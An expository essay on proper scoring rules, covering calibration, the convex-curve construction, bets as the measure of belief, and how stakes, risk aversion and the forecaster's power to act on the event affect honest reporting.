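# Is reporting a probability under a proper scoring rule choosing an action?

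## What does a proper scoring rule reward?

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a probability forecast and the eventual outcome and returns a number, which can serve as a payment or a grade. Meteorologists devised such rules to check weather forecasts. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes their spread to economics, where researchers use them to elicit people's beliefs, and to forecasting tournaments such as Metaculus, which rank contestants by them. Most interest is in "proper" rules, under which a forecaster expects to do best by stating the probability it actually holds. Honest forecasting then looks like pure description, because the forecaster states a belief and the forecast doesn't change the weather. Whether it is also choosing an action, like carrying an umbrella or selling a share, depends first on what these rules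 reward.

Take a weather forecaster who believes that rain tomorrow is 70% likely. Her employer pays her by the quadratic score: twice the probability she gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities she gave. If she reports 0.7 for rain, and so 0.3 for a dry day, the squares add up to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Rain then earns her 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 and a dry day earns her 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02. By her own lights her expected score is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. She could also exaggerate, or play safe:

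| Report for rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score, if she believes 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

A report of 0.9 scores higher if it rains, but so much lower on a dry day that her expected score falls by 0.08. In general, if p is the report and q is the belief, the expected score is 2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − p² − (1 − p)². An honest report has an expected score of q² + (1 − q)², which is higher by 2(p − q)². Reporting a probability above or below the belief therefore always lowers the expected score, and the loss grows with the square of the distance between them.

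The squared terms in the score make 0.7 her best report. Raising the report from 0.7 to 0.71 adds about 0.012 to her score if it rains and subtracts about 0.028 if it stays dry. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, the gain and the loss cancel, and her average score is lower at any report further from 0.7 in either direction. A simpler rule gives her a score equal to the probability she assigned to what happened. An honest report would again score 0.58 on average, but a report of 1.0 would score 0.70, so she would do best to claim certainty whenever rain seemed more likely than not. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reject this linear score for the same fault, despite its intuitive appeal.

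In general notation, S(p, i) is the score for report p when outcome i happens, and S(p, q) is the expected score for report p when the outcome follows the probabilities q. A scoring rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, which means that no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q, so every other report has a lower expected score. For example, a rule that gives a score of 1 when the outcome the forecaster rated more likely happens, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. Our forecaster expects a score of 0.7 whether she reports 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99.

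Two strictly proper rules are especially common. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With the sign reversed, it is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*). The Brier score is a penalty equal to the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared gap between the probability given and the truth (1 if the outcome happened, 0 if not). For yes-or-no events, many authors now count only one of the two gaps, which halves the score. The quadratic score is 1 minus the original Brier score. If a forecaster reports a 0.7 probability of rain and it rains, the original Brier score is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 and the quadratic score is 0.82.

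A given forecaster's best report is the same under every strictly proper rule, but different rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress. Suppose that over a hundred days one forecaster claims certainty every day and is wrong once, while another always gives probability 0.7 to the outcome that occurs. The first has the higher average quadratic score, 0.98 to 0.82, but her logarithmic score is minus infinity because she once gave probability zero to something that happened.

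### Calibration and the score

Other people can't see a forecaster's belief, but they can see her record, which they usually test for calibration. The statistician Philip Dawid defined calibration in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if, for any probability, it rains on that proportion of the days when she put the chance of rain close to it. For example, it rains on 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain.

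A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example of ten actual forecasts, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who said 0.3 every time would be perfectly calibrated and would get a Brier score of 0.42, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. They did better because they tended to give rain a higher probability on the occasions when it rained, while a constant forecast gives it the same probability every time.

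A forecaster can also score very well with poor calibration. Had she said 0.9 on each of the three wet occasions and 0.1 on each of the seven dry ones, she would have been poorly calibrated, since it rained every time she said 0.9 and never when she said 0.1, but her Brier score would have been 0.02. Her forecasts would have been high in what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts themselves. They describe the goal of forecasting as maximum sharpness subject to calibration, and a proper score depends on both. Overconfidence still worsens the score. In a longer series of 85 forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained in only half of the cases where the forecasters had put rain at 80% or more, and he concluded that they should adjust their scale.

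Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only over the same set of situations, since some places and seasons are easier to predict than others. Meteorologists have tried to correct for this with "skill scores", which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, typically one based on past climate. Skill scores are usually improper even when the underlying rule is proper, so a forecaster can raise her expected score by reporting probabilities that differ from her beliefs.

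### A convex curve behind every proper rule

A single method produces all proper scoring rules, including the quadratic and logarithmic scores, and it can be shown in a diagram.

We can plot an honest forecaster's expected score against her probability of rain, q. For the quadratic score, this gives the curve G(q) = q² + (1 − q)², which falls from 1 at either end to 0.5 in the middle and has a height of 0.58 at q = 0.7. Reporting a probability amounts to picking the straight line that touches the curve at that probability. The line's height at q = 1 is her score if it rains, and its height at q = 0 is her score if it stays dry. As the table shows, the line that touches at 0.7 gives 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it stays dry, while the steeper line at 0.9 gives 0.98 and −0.62.

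Her expected score is the height of the chosen line at her belief. At a belief of 0.7, the line for the honest report touches the bowl at a height of 0.58, while the line for a report of 0.9 passes below it, at 0.50. She therefore loses 0.08 in expected score by exaggerating, the gap between the bowl and the line. Each line touches the bowl from underneath and never rises above it, so no report can do better than the one whose line touches the bowl at her belief. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) has a diagram of the same construction but measures the gaps at the two edges, where they equal the forecaster's loss once the outcome is known. After a report of 0.7 and rain, that loss is 0.18, which is the Brier score again.

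In symbols, S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)·(q − p), where g(p) is the slope of the curve at p, or a list of slopes if there are more than two outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery prove, under mild technical conditions, that a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when it has this form for some strictly convex G, meaning a curve that bends upwards with no straight stretches. Straight stretches matter because all reports on the same one get the same expected score. For example, the curve is a V for the rule that gives 1 point when the outcome you rated likelier happens. All reports above 0.5 lie on the V's right arm, so reporting 0.51 gets the same expected score as reporting 0.99.

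A second consequence of convexity is that the rules reward informed beliefs as well as honest reports. Suppose our forecaster can look at a radar image before she reports, and expects it to move her belief to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability. If she looks and reports honestly, her expected score will be either 0.82 or 0.50, which averages 0.66, compared with 0.58 if she does not look. Because the curve bends upwards, information that may change a belief always raises the expected score.

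### The assumption that the forecast changes nothing

The theory began with a complaint by Brier, who worked at the U.S. Weather Bureau, that existing ways of grading forecasts tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to analyse how a forecast will affect one's grade than to analyse the weather. He wanted a scheme that would not influence forecasters in any undesirable way. Two years later, I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score. In 1956, John McCarthy stated the idea of propriety in its modern form and linked it to convex functions. Leonard Savage used it in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, which treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. In the same year, Hendrickson and Buehler extended McCarthy's result in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971), and Gneiting and Raftery later gave it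 the general form above.

In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled imagining a client who paid a weatherman for advice and first had to get him to disclose his actual subjective probabilities. The weatherman could also run experiments at his own expense, and the client wanted him to run the right ones. McCarthy's 1956 paper stated an assumption that most later authors left unstated: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*).

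This assumption enters the calculation above, which kept the chance of rain at 0.7 whether the report was 0.7 or 0.9. In the definition of propriety, q likewise appears on both sides of S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q), and only the report varies. The assumption is harmless for rain, but much less so for a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto other roads, or for a newspaper's prediction of a bank run, which depositors read before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Each report then comes with its own probability of the outcome, and the inequality no longer shows which report is best.

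Describing these cases requires a reaction function f, where f(p) is the probability of the outcome once the forecaster has reported p. A fixed point is a report p that is still correct after the forecaster announces it, so f(p) = p. Not every reaction function has a fixed point.

An honest report under a proper rule is no evidence that the forecaster is indifferent to the weather. Suppose that she owns a farm and that rain would be worth 10 to her, many times anything she could earn from the score. She still does best to report 0.7, because the farm adds 7 to her expectation whatever she reports. As Waghmare and Ziegel note, adding an amount that depends only on the outcome never changes which report is best. She may care enormously about the weather but have no way to act on that through her forecast. McCarthy considered the opposite case, in which the result of a business depends entirely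 on one contractor's actions. In the letter to Shubik, he conjectured that the only way to motivate the contractor fully is to sell him the business.

The question of whether reporting a probability is choosing an action can mean several things. One is whether the report is an act at all, something the forecaster does and could have done otherwise, like placing a bet. Another is whether she chooses the report for its effects. A traffic forecaster, for example, might announce a jam because the announcement will clear the road, or because it will make her forecast come true. A third is whether she prefers some outcomes to others, as the farmer prefers rain, regardless of how they affect her score.

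## Is stating a probability already an act?

Stating a probability is an act in the everyday sense. Several founders of modern probability theory went further and held that a person's degree of belief shows in what she is willing to do, especially in the bets she would accept. On that view, someone who says rain is 70% likely has committed herself to certain bets, even if nobody pays her for accuracy.

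### Belief as a readiness to bet

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the philosopher Frank Ramsey measured a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. Someone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run, and she would stay at home if she doubted it enough. The traditional way to measure her belief was to propose a bet and find the lowest odds she would accept. Ramsey considered this sound in principle but inexact, partly because an extra pound means less to a rich person and partly because some people enjoy gambling and others hate it.

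Ramsey's solution was to replace money with whatever the person values. He started from an event she doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin toss. If she prefers one prize to another but doesn't mind which she gets on heads and which on tails, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Ramsey could then use the coin to compare prizes. If a third prize seemed to her as good as a toss for the other two, its value had to lie halfway between theirs. Repeating this gave him a scale of value, and the odds she accepted on that scale measured how strongly she believed it would rain. Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey dropped this psychological reading and treated probability as a condition of consistency within the theory that people act to maximise their expected utility.

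The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti also started from bets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane reconstruct his scheme in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. A person names a price for a ticket that pays 1 if some event happens. An opponent then decides whether to buy such tickets from her or sell them to her, and how many. If she prices a rain ticket at 0.7 and a dry-day ticket at 0.4, the opponent can sell her both for 1.10, and she will get back exactly 1 whatever the weather. De Finetti called a person's prices coherent if no opponent can guarantee her a loss like this. Coherent prices obey the laws of probability, so the prices for rain and for a dry day must add up to 1.

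### A scoring rule as a menu of bets

A report under a scoring rule is exactly what Leonard Savage, the American statistician who built a general theory of decision on the work of Ramsey and de Finetti, called an act. In Savage's theory an act is a function from states to consequences, which fixes what you will get in each way the world might turn out. Reporting 0.7 under the quadratic score is the act that yields 0.82 in the state "rain" and 0.02 in the state "dry". Reporting 0.9 is a different act, which yields 0.98 and −0.62. Schervish and colleagues prove their theorems this way, taking the set of possible forecasts as the "action space" of a decision problem and the score as the loss.

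Each of these acts is also a bundle of small bets, an idea that goes back to Savage's 1971 paper on elicitation. Suppose a hundred tickets are for sale, each paying 0.04 points if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. The cheapest costs 0.5% of its prize, the next 1.5%, and so on up to 99.5%. If an extra point is always worth the same to a forecaster who believes that rain is 70% likely, she values each ticket at 70% of its prize, so she buys the seventy cheapest.

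Her seventy tickets will pay 2.80 between them if it rains. Their average price is 35% of the prize, so they cost her 0.98. She also has a starting balance, over which she has no choice, of −1 if it rains and +1 if it stays dry. (This is what the quadratic score pays for a report of zero.) Her total is −1 + 2.80 − 0.98 = 0.82 if it rains and 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 if it doesn't, which are exactly her scores for a report of 0.7. The same sums work for other reports:

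| Report for rain | Tickets bought | Prizes if it rains | Total cost | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 2.80 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 3.60 | 1.62 | 0.98 | −0.62 |

The tickets also explain why she loses 0.08 in expected score by exaggerating to 0.9. If she reports honestly, she buys every ticket that she considers a bargain and no others. If she reports 0.9, she buys twenty more tickets at an average of 80% of the prize, paying 0.64 for prizes that are worth 0.56 to her. If she reports a cautious 0.5, she passes up twenty tickets at an average of 60% of the prize, saving 0.48 but giving up prizes that are worth 0.56 to her.

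We can make the tickets as small and as numerous as we like. Under the quadratic score, a report of p earns 4p − 2p² − 1 if it rains and 1 − 2p² if it stays dry. Raising the report from t by a tiny amount dt adds 4(1 − t)dt to the score if it rains and subtracts 4t·dt if it doesn't. Buying 4dt tickets that each cost t and pay 1 if it rains has the same effect. Someone who believes the probability of rain is q expects to gain 4(q − t)dt, which is positive while t is below q, so she should raise her report until it reaches q. Reporting p is like telling a broker to buy tickets at every price up to p and none above it.

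Other proper rules differ only in how many tickets they put on sale at each price. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, gave a method for comparing forecasters that has every proper scoring rule as a special case, along with every simple problem in which someone has to decide between two actions. In the formula that goes with it, w(t) is the number of tickets on sale at price t. Compared with a perfect forecast, a forecaster who reports p loses the following amounts:

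- if it rains, the integral of (1 − t)w(t) from p to 1, which is the profit on the tickets she turned down;
- if it stays dry, the integral of t·w(t) from 0 to p, which is the cost of the tickets she bought.

For the quadratic score, w(t) is 4 at every price. For the logarithmic score it is 1/(t(1 − t)), which is also 4 at a price of 0.5 but about 101 at a price of 0.01 or 0.99. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who reports a probability close to 1 therefore buys a very large number of expensive tickets. Their total cost has no limit if she reports exactly 1, which is why she scores minus infinity if she does so and is wrong. A rule is strictly proper if tickets are on sale in every range of prices, however narrow. If none were on sale between 0.6 and 0.8, reports of 0.65 and 0.75 would buy the same tickets, and she would have no reason to prefer either.

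### From decisions back to scores

Conversely, any decision problem yields a proper scoring rule. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The scorer specifies the loss from each available action under each outcome, finds the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast, and scores the forecast by the loss that action actually incurs. An honest report leads to the action the forecaster thinks best, so she can't expect a better score from any other report, though another report may lead to the same action.

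Suppose that getting soaked is a loss of 10 for you and carrying an umbrella is a loss of 3. You should carry one if the probability of rain is above 0.3. If you act on a forecaster's report and score her by your own losses, she loses 3 for any report above 0.3, whatever the weather. For any report below 0.3, she loses 10 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. In terms of the menu, there is a single ticket, with a prize of 10 and a price of 3. The rule is proper but far from strictly proper, since you carry an umbrella whether she reports 0.31 or 0.99, and her score is the same.

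Gerding and colleagues apply the recipe to hospital supplies. A planner has 10 units to share between two regions and wants to leave as little need unmet as possible. One forecast puts average need at 1 unit in the first region and 4 in the second, while another puts it at 2 and 8. With the distribution in their example, both forecasts lead the planner to send 2 units to the first region and 8 to the second. If the regions then need 1 and 10, 2 units of need go unmet. A planner who knew the needs in advance would still have left 1 unmet, so both forecasts get the same score, 1 unit of avoidable shortage, although one predicted twice as much need as the other. Gerding and colleagues consider only supplies such as beds and ventilators, which meet need without changing it, and exclude vaccines.

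A single decision gives a crude scoring rule, but a forecast may serve many people with different thresholds. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of these people's losses reproduces the quadratic score, apart from its scale and starting point. The philosopher Levinstein applies the same reasoning to one person who does not know what decisions she will face. She can value her degree of belief by averaging over the good and bad decisions she might base on it, and by Schervish's theorem the resulting measure is a proper scoring rule. Pruss (2013), in *Scoring rules and outcomes of betting behavior*, suggests that measuring how close a belief is to the truth is equivalent to measuring how well its owner would do by betting on it, at least for a single proposition.

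The same number can therefore mean different things under different rules. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) describes the "meaning" of an action as the range of beliefs for which it is the best choice. By that standard, a report of 0.7 under the quadratic score means a belief of 0.7. Under the umbrella rule, it means only a belief of at least 0.3. Under the linear score, which rewards claims of certainty, 0.7 is a sensible report only for someone whose belief is exactly 0.5.

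A report reveals the same belief under every strictly proper scoring rule, but the bets attached to it depend on the rule. Raising a report from 0.98 to 0.99 buys tickets with prizes of 0.04 under the quadratic score and about 0.70 under the logarithmic one. If you know only that the rule was strictly proper, you can recover a forecaster's belief from her report but not what she was risking.

### Believers who do not bet

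In 2007, the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued that all the main attempts to explain degrees of belief through bets or preferences fail, from de Finetti's bets to Ramsey's theory and its successors. One of their cases is a Zen monk who has opinions about how likely things are but no preferences. He may be quite sure that it will rain, yet he would accept no bet, because he wants nothing that a bet could win him. Eriksson and Hájek concluded that we should treat "degree of belief" as a basic concept that we use to explain rational action but don't define in terms of it.

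Defining the monk's belief as the bets he would accept if he cared about winning doesn't always work, because making a bet can alter the thing you are betting on. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, point out that your belief in a proposition may differ from your belief that it would be true if you bet on it. Suppose a man who hardly ever gambles is 95% sure that he will make no bets this week. He should pay nothing for a ticket that wins if he makes none, because buying it would make it lose. A scoring rule would have the same problem if he had to forecast whether anyone will pay him for a forecast this week.

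A different worry concerns sincerity. A meteorologist who tells her neighbour that there is a 70% chance of rain is saying what she thinks, while a contestant who types 0.7 into a box to earn points is making a move in a game, like a bidder at an auction. Nobody accuses a bidder of lying if he offers less than he thinks a painting is worth. Similarly, a contestant under the linear score who types 1.0 while believing 0.7 is hardly lying if everyone knows the rules. Under a strictly proper rule, the best move is to report the probability one believes, but the meteorologist's remark to her neighbour is still not a bet.

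Many forecasters never see the score. Gerding and colleagues tested their allocation rule on forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions that teams had made before and during the Omicron wave of January 2022. They found that it could rank the forecasts quite differently from a standard accuracy score. The teams had submitted their forecasts before the rule existed, so they can't have been choosing how to divide up hospital supplies. Hullman and colleagues found a related problem in 46 recent studies of people making decisions with help from AI predictions. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but in only 10 of the 39 did at least one version of the experiment give participants enough information to work out the best response. Participants who have to guess how they will be scored will guess differently, so the same answer can be a different act for each of them.

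### De Finetti's change of method

De Finetti himself came to distrust bets as a way of finding out what people believe. One person names a price and her opponent chooses whether to buy or sell, so she can profit by considering what he believes. Suppose she believes that rain is 70% likely but expects him to believe 90%. She can name a price of 0.85 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, expecting him to buy. Each ticket she sells then brings her an expected profit of 0.15, whereas an honest price of 0.70 would bring an expected profit of zero. Her price therefore depends on what she expects him to believe as well as on what she believes.

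In his later work, de Finetti therefore removed the opponent and imposed a penalty of the same kind as the Brier score. The person who gave 0.7 to rain and 0.4 to a dry day now receives a penalty of 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 if it rains and 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85 if it doesn't. Had she said 0.65 and 0.35, which add up to 1, the penalties would have been lower in both cases, at 0.245 and 0.845. De Finetti proved that whenever a person's numbers expose her to a sure loss in the betting game, some other numbers would give her a lower penalty whatever the outcome. Schervish and colleagues extend the equivalence from the Brier score to other strictly proper rules, under mild conditions.

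De Finetti's switch from bets to scores answers the complaint about strategy, but it doesn't help with the monk, who cares as little about penalties as about winnings. That problem depends on what de Finetti thought bets and scores were for. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that he meant them as ways of measuring belief, not defining it, even though he used the phrase "operational definition". On this reading, a person has opinions before anyone offers her a bet, just as a battery has a voltage before anyone connects a voltmeter. Berkovitz's best evidence is the switch itself. If a person's probability were her betting price by definition, de Finetti could not have worried that the price might misrepresent it, and replacing bets with scores would have changed what he meant by probability.

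I see no reason to reject this reply to Eriksson and Hájek, although de Finetti's own wording was not always so careful. On this reading, the monk is like a battery that the instrument can't measure, and the man who never gambles is like one that the instrument disturbs. The comparison works less well for someone who has never thought about the question. Berkovitz himself notes that an invitation to bet may prompt a person to work out a number for the first time, and in that case there was no number to measure beforehand.

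### What the choice of a report reveals

A report under a scoring rule is an act whichever side is right in these disputes about what belief is. The ticket arithmetic depends only on the report, the rule and the outcome, so a forecaster who states what she believes without thinking about the score picks the same bundle of tickets as one who works out the payoffs. This holds even if her belief is separate from the bundle, and whether or not she chose the belief. Where there is no rule, as in the conversation with the neighbour, stating a probability is still something she does, but it has no particular set of payoffs attached to it.

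It is much harder to infer from this that the forecaster has preferences about the weather. In Savage's theory, people have preferences among consequences, and through these among acts. States are only the ways things may turn out. The forecaster's consequences are scores, and rain is a state. When she buys the seventieth ticket but not the seventy-first, she shows that her probability of rain is about 0.7 and that she prefers more points to fewer. A farmer who wants rain buys the same seventy tickets as anyone else who thinks it 70% likely.

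Savage's definition also includes McCarthy's assumption, because an act determines what the forecaster gets in each state but does not influence which state occurs. If her report could cause or prevent rain, rain would no longer be a state in Savage's sense, and she might choose a report for the weather it would bring. A weather forecaster cannot affect the weather this way, but once she has reported 0.7, she has a reason to hope for rain, because she will score 0.80 more if it comes.

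## Does a forecaster who cares only about its score care what happens?

A forecaster who wants only points will hope for rain after reporting a 0.7 chance of it, but only because of that report. Under the quadratic score, once she has reported p, rain is worth 4p − 2 points more to her than a dry day. After a report of 0.3 she would hope just as strongly for a dry day, and after a report of 0.5 she would have no preference. Before she reports, she has no reason to favour rain or dry weather, though she does have a reason to want weather that is easy to predict.

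### The preference for predictability

An honest forecaster's expected score is the height of the curve G at her belief. Under the quadratic score, she expects 0.50 points for an event she thinks is 50% likely, 0.82 for one she thinks is 90% likely, and 1 for one she is certain will happen. She also expects 0.82 for an event she thinks is only 10% likely, because she is 90% confident that it won't happen. The logarithmic score gives the same order, with expected scores of about −0.69 at 50%, −0.33 at 90% and 0 at certainty.

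Suppose she can choose between jobs in two cities. It rains on half of all days in the first and on one day in ten in the second, and she can't tell beforehand which days will be wet in either city. She should take the second job, which will earn her an extra 0.32 points a day on average. She would like it equally well if it rained there on nine days in ten, so she isn't choosing it because the city is drier.

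Better information, such as the radar image described earlier, would also satisfy this preference. Being close to certain helps her score equally whether she gets there by learning more or by moving somewhere simpler.

If her report doesn't affect the weather, she can't use it to make the world more predictable. Claiming 0.99 for a 50% event leaves the event at 50% and cuts her expected score from 0.50 to 0.02. But she can act on her preference by choosing what to forecast. In a tournament that ranks people by their average score and lets them pick their questions, she should pick the easy ones.

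*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) states that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the distribution of outcomes is more extreme. This is true of the standard quadratic and logarithmic scores, which treat all outcomes alike, but not of every strictly proper rule. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) writes the logarithmic score as a·log pᵢ + bᵢ, where a is positive and bᵢ can be any constant for each outcome i, so a strictly proper rule can include a fixed bonus for rain.

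Suppose her employer adds one point to the quadratic score whenever it rains. Her expected score from honest reporting is now G(q) + q, which is 1.00 when rain is 50% likely and 0.88 when it is 30% likely, so she would rather face the less predictable day. In the diagram, the bonus tilts the bowl upwards towards rain. She still cares only about her score, but she now wants rain because her employer's bonus makes rain raise that score.

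### Why a stake in the outcome leaves the report unchanged

The bonus for rain doesn't tempt her to misreport, just as owning a farm didn't earlier, and a short proof covers every other stake she might have. Let v(i) be the value to her of outcome i, in the same units as the score, and suppose that she adds the two together. If she believes q and reports p, her expected total is

S(p, q) + Σ qᵢv(i).

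The sum on the right is the average value of the outcomes according to her own beliefs. Since p doesn't appear in it, it cancels when we compare an honest report with any other. The advantage of honesty is S(q, q) − S(p, q), the same as if she had no stake, and under the quadratic score this is still 2(p − q)². So if the honest report was her only best report without the stake, it still is.

Here are the expected totals for three forecasters who all believe that rain is 70% likely:

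| Report for rain | No stake | Rain is worth 10 | Rain costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 7.50 | −6.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 7.58 | −6.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 7.50 | −6.50 |

The three forecasters feel very differently about rain, but each loses 0.08 by moving from 0.7 to either of the other reports. As long as they share the same beliefs, they will submit identical forecasts, so even a long record of honest forecasts is no evidence that a forecaster doesn't care whether it rains.

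The proof depends on three assumptions. Her report must not change the probabilities q. It must also not change what the outcomes are worth to her, as it would if someone used it to make a decision she cared about. (Boutilier imagines a forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall, which the mayor will hire for a ceremony if the forecast probability of rain is high enough.) Finally, her utility must be the sum of the score and the stake, which is often false when the score is money.

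### When money rides on the event

Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler examined this problem in a 1988 paper, reprinted by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. Their "no-stakes condition" holds when an expert has no stake in an event apart from the payment for forecasting it. They showed that honest reporting does not require this condition if an extra pound is always worth the same to the expert. If its value depends on how much money she already has, a proper scoring rule can lead her to report dishonestly even when the condition holds.

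Suppose our forecaster values money at its square root, so that £4 is only twice as good as £1. She has no other money, and her employer pays her £1 plus £1 for every point of the quadratic score. An honest report of 0.7 would earn her £1.82 if it rains and £1.02 if it stays dry. She does slightly better by reporting about 0.65, which earns £1.75 or £1.15, because she dislikes the risk of the lower payment. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* says that Winkler and Allan Murphy found this pattern in 1970. For the utility functions they examined, risk-averse people reported nearly equal probabilities for all outcomes, while people who enjoyed risk reported very sharp forecasts.

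This distortion is small if the payments are small. To someone with £10,000 in the bank, one more pound is worth almost the same whether it rains or not, so she will report a probability very close to 0.7. Kadane and Winkler proved that, under the no-stakes condition, the report approaches the belief as the payments approach zero.

Small payments don't help if she has a stake in the outcome. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is 0.7, and she owns a farm that will leave her with £40,000 if it rains but only £10,000 if it stays dry. With a square-root utility, an extra pound is worth twice as much to her in the dry case, when she is poorer. She therefore weights her earnings from the forecast by 0.7 × 1 if it rains and 0.3 × 2 if it doesn't. These weights are in the ratio 7 to 6, so her best report is the same as that of a forecaster with no stake who puts the odds of rain at 7 to 6, which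 is 7/13, or about 0.54.

This report works as insurance. Compared with reporting an honest 0.7, she gets about 24p less if it rains and 40p more if the crop fails. By her own beliefs she loses 5p on average, a premium she is glad to pay. A caterer with the opposite stake, who will have £10,000 if it rains and £40,000 if it doesn't, would insure against rain by reporting 0.82.

Lotteries, which Kadane and Winkler also considered, have the same weakness. In one version, the forecaster compares winning a small prize if it rains with winning the same prize if she draws a winning ball from an urn. She names the chance of a winning draw that would make the two equally attractive. If she has no other stakes, she names 0.7 however much she dislikes risk, because she either gets the one prize or doesn't. Our farmer names 0.54. She wins the rain prize only when she is already rich, but she may win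 the urn prize when she is poor, so she accepts a lower chance from the urn.

Kadane and Winkler obtained particularly extreme results for an expert in a market at equilibrium, which the menu of tickets from the previous section can illustrate. Suppose anyone can buy or sell, for 50p, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Our forecaster's probability of rain is 0.7, so she buys tickets until she has taken on as much risk as she wants at that price. Her employer then offers to pay her by the quadratic score. She should refuse every ticket on the scoring rule's menu that costs more than half its prize, because the market sells the same thing for less, and take every cheaper one, because she can resell it at a profit. She therefore reports 0.5. Anyone else who can trade freely in that market would report the same number, whatever they believe, so the employer learns only the market price.

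Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, used theory and an experiment to study how people's reports are affected by larger payments, a financial stake in the event, and the chance to hedge with another action. They found "complex distortions" in the reports and doubted that proper scoring rules can recover true beliefs in economic settings generally.

An employer who knows how a forecaster values money can correct for it by paying her the amount whose utility equals her proper score (Fang et al., 2010). For the forecaster with no other money, this means squaring the original payment. An honest 0.7 then earns £3.31 or £1.04, which she values at 1.82 and 1.02, so she is back to maximising the plain score. To do the same for the farmer, the employer would also need to know how wealthy she will be in each kind of weather.

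### When belief and value are hard to separate

A forecaster with no stake in the outcome and no dislike of risk can still misreport if the payment is worth more in one outcome than in the other. Suppose an economist believes there is a 70% chance that prices will double by the end of the year, and her client will pay her £1 for each point she scores when the year is over. If prices double, each pound will buy half as much. She therefore weighs the two cases at 0.7 × ½ and 0.3 × 1, a ratio of 7 to 6, and reports 0.54 instead of 0.7.

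In general, if a point is worth k₁ to her when the event happens and k₀ when it doesn't, she reports as if her odds were qk₁ to (1 − q)k₀. Economists call this state-dependent utility. The farmer fits this formula, because her harvest determines how much she needs another pound. A fixed bonus for rain cancels when she compares reports, because it adds the same amount whatever she reports, but a change in the value of a point multiplies the score and doesn't cancel.

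Someone who sees only the report of 0.54 can't tell whether the economist believes 0.54 and values a pound equally in both cases, or believes 0.7 and values it half as much if prices double. Either kind of economist would make the same choices over every payment the client could offer in pounds. The client can correct for inflation by doubling the fee if prices double, because its effect on the value of a pound is public knowledge, but can't correct for private feelings in this way. A campaign worker might get no pleasure from winning a bet if her candidate loses. If she reports a low chance of his losing, she could be confident in him or just indifferent to money if he loses.

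The methods of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage all have this difficulty, because they assume that a prize keeps its value whatever happens. That assumption is true by definition for a forecaster that cares only about its score and values every point equally, but it may be false for people, who want the score for what it will buy or how it will make them feel.

### Acting on the event after the forecast

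So far we have assumed that the forecaster can't interfere with the event. If she can, her preference for predictability gives her a motive to do so. Suppose an employee believes there is a 70% chance that her firm will release a product on time, and the firm pays her by the quadratic score. An honest report has an expected score of 0.58. She could instead report 1 and work nights to make sure the product is released on time, which would earn her a score of 1. She could also earn a score of 1 by reporting 0 and sabotaging the product, which would probably take less work.

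Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give this kind of sabotage as an example. Another is a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen, which might encourage someone to carry one out. They describe all the "principal-aligned" proper scoring rules, which give forecasters no incentive to act against the interests of whoever is paying.

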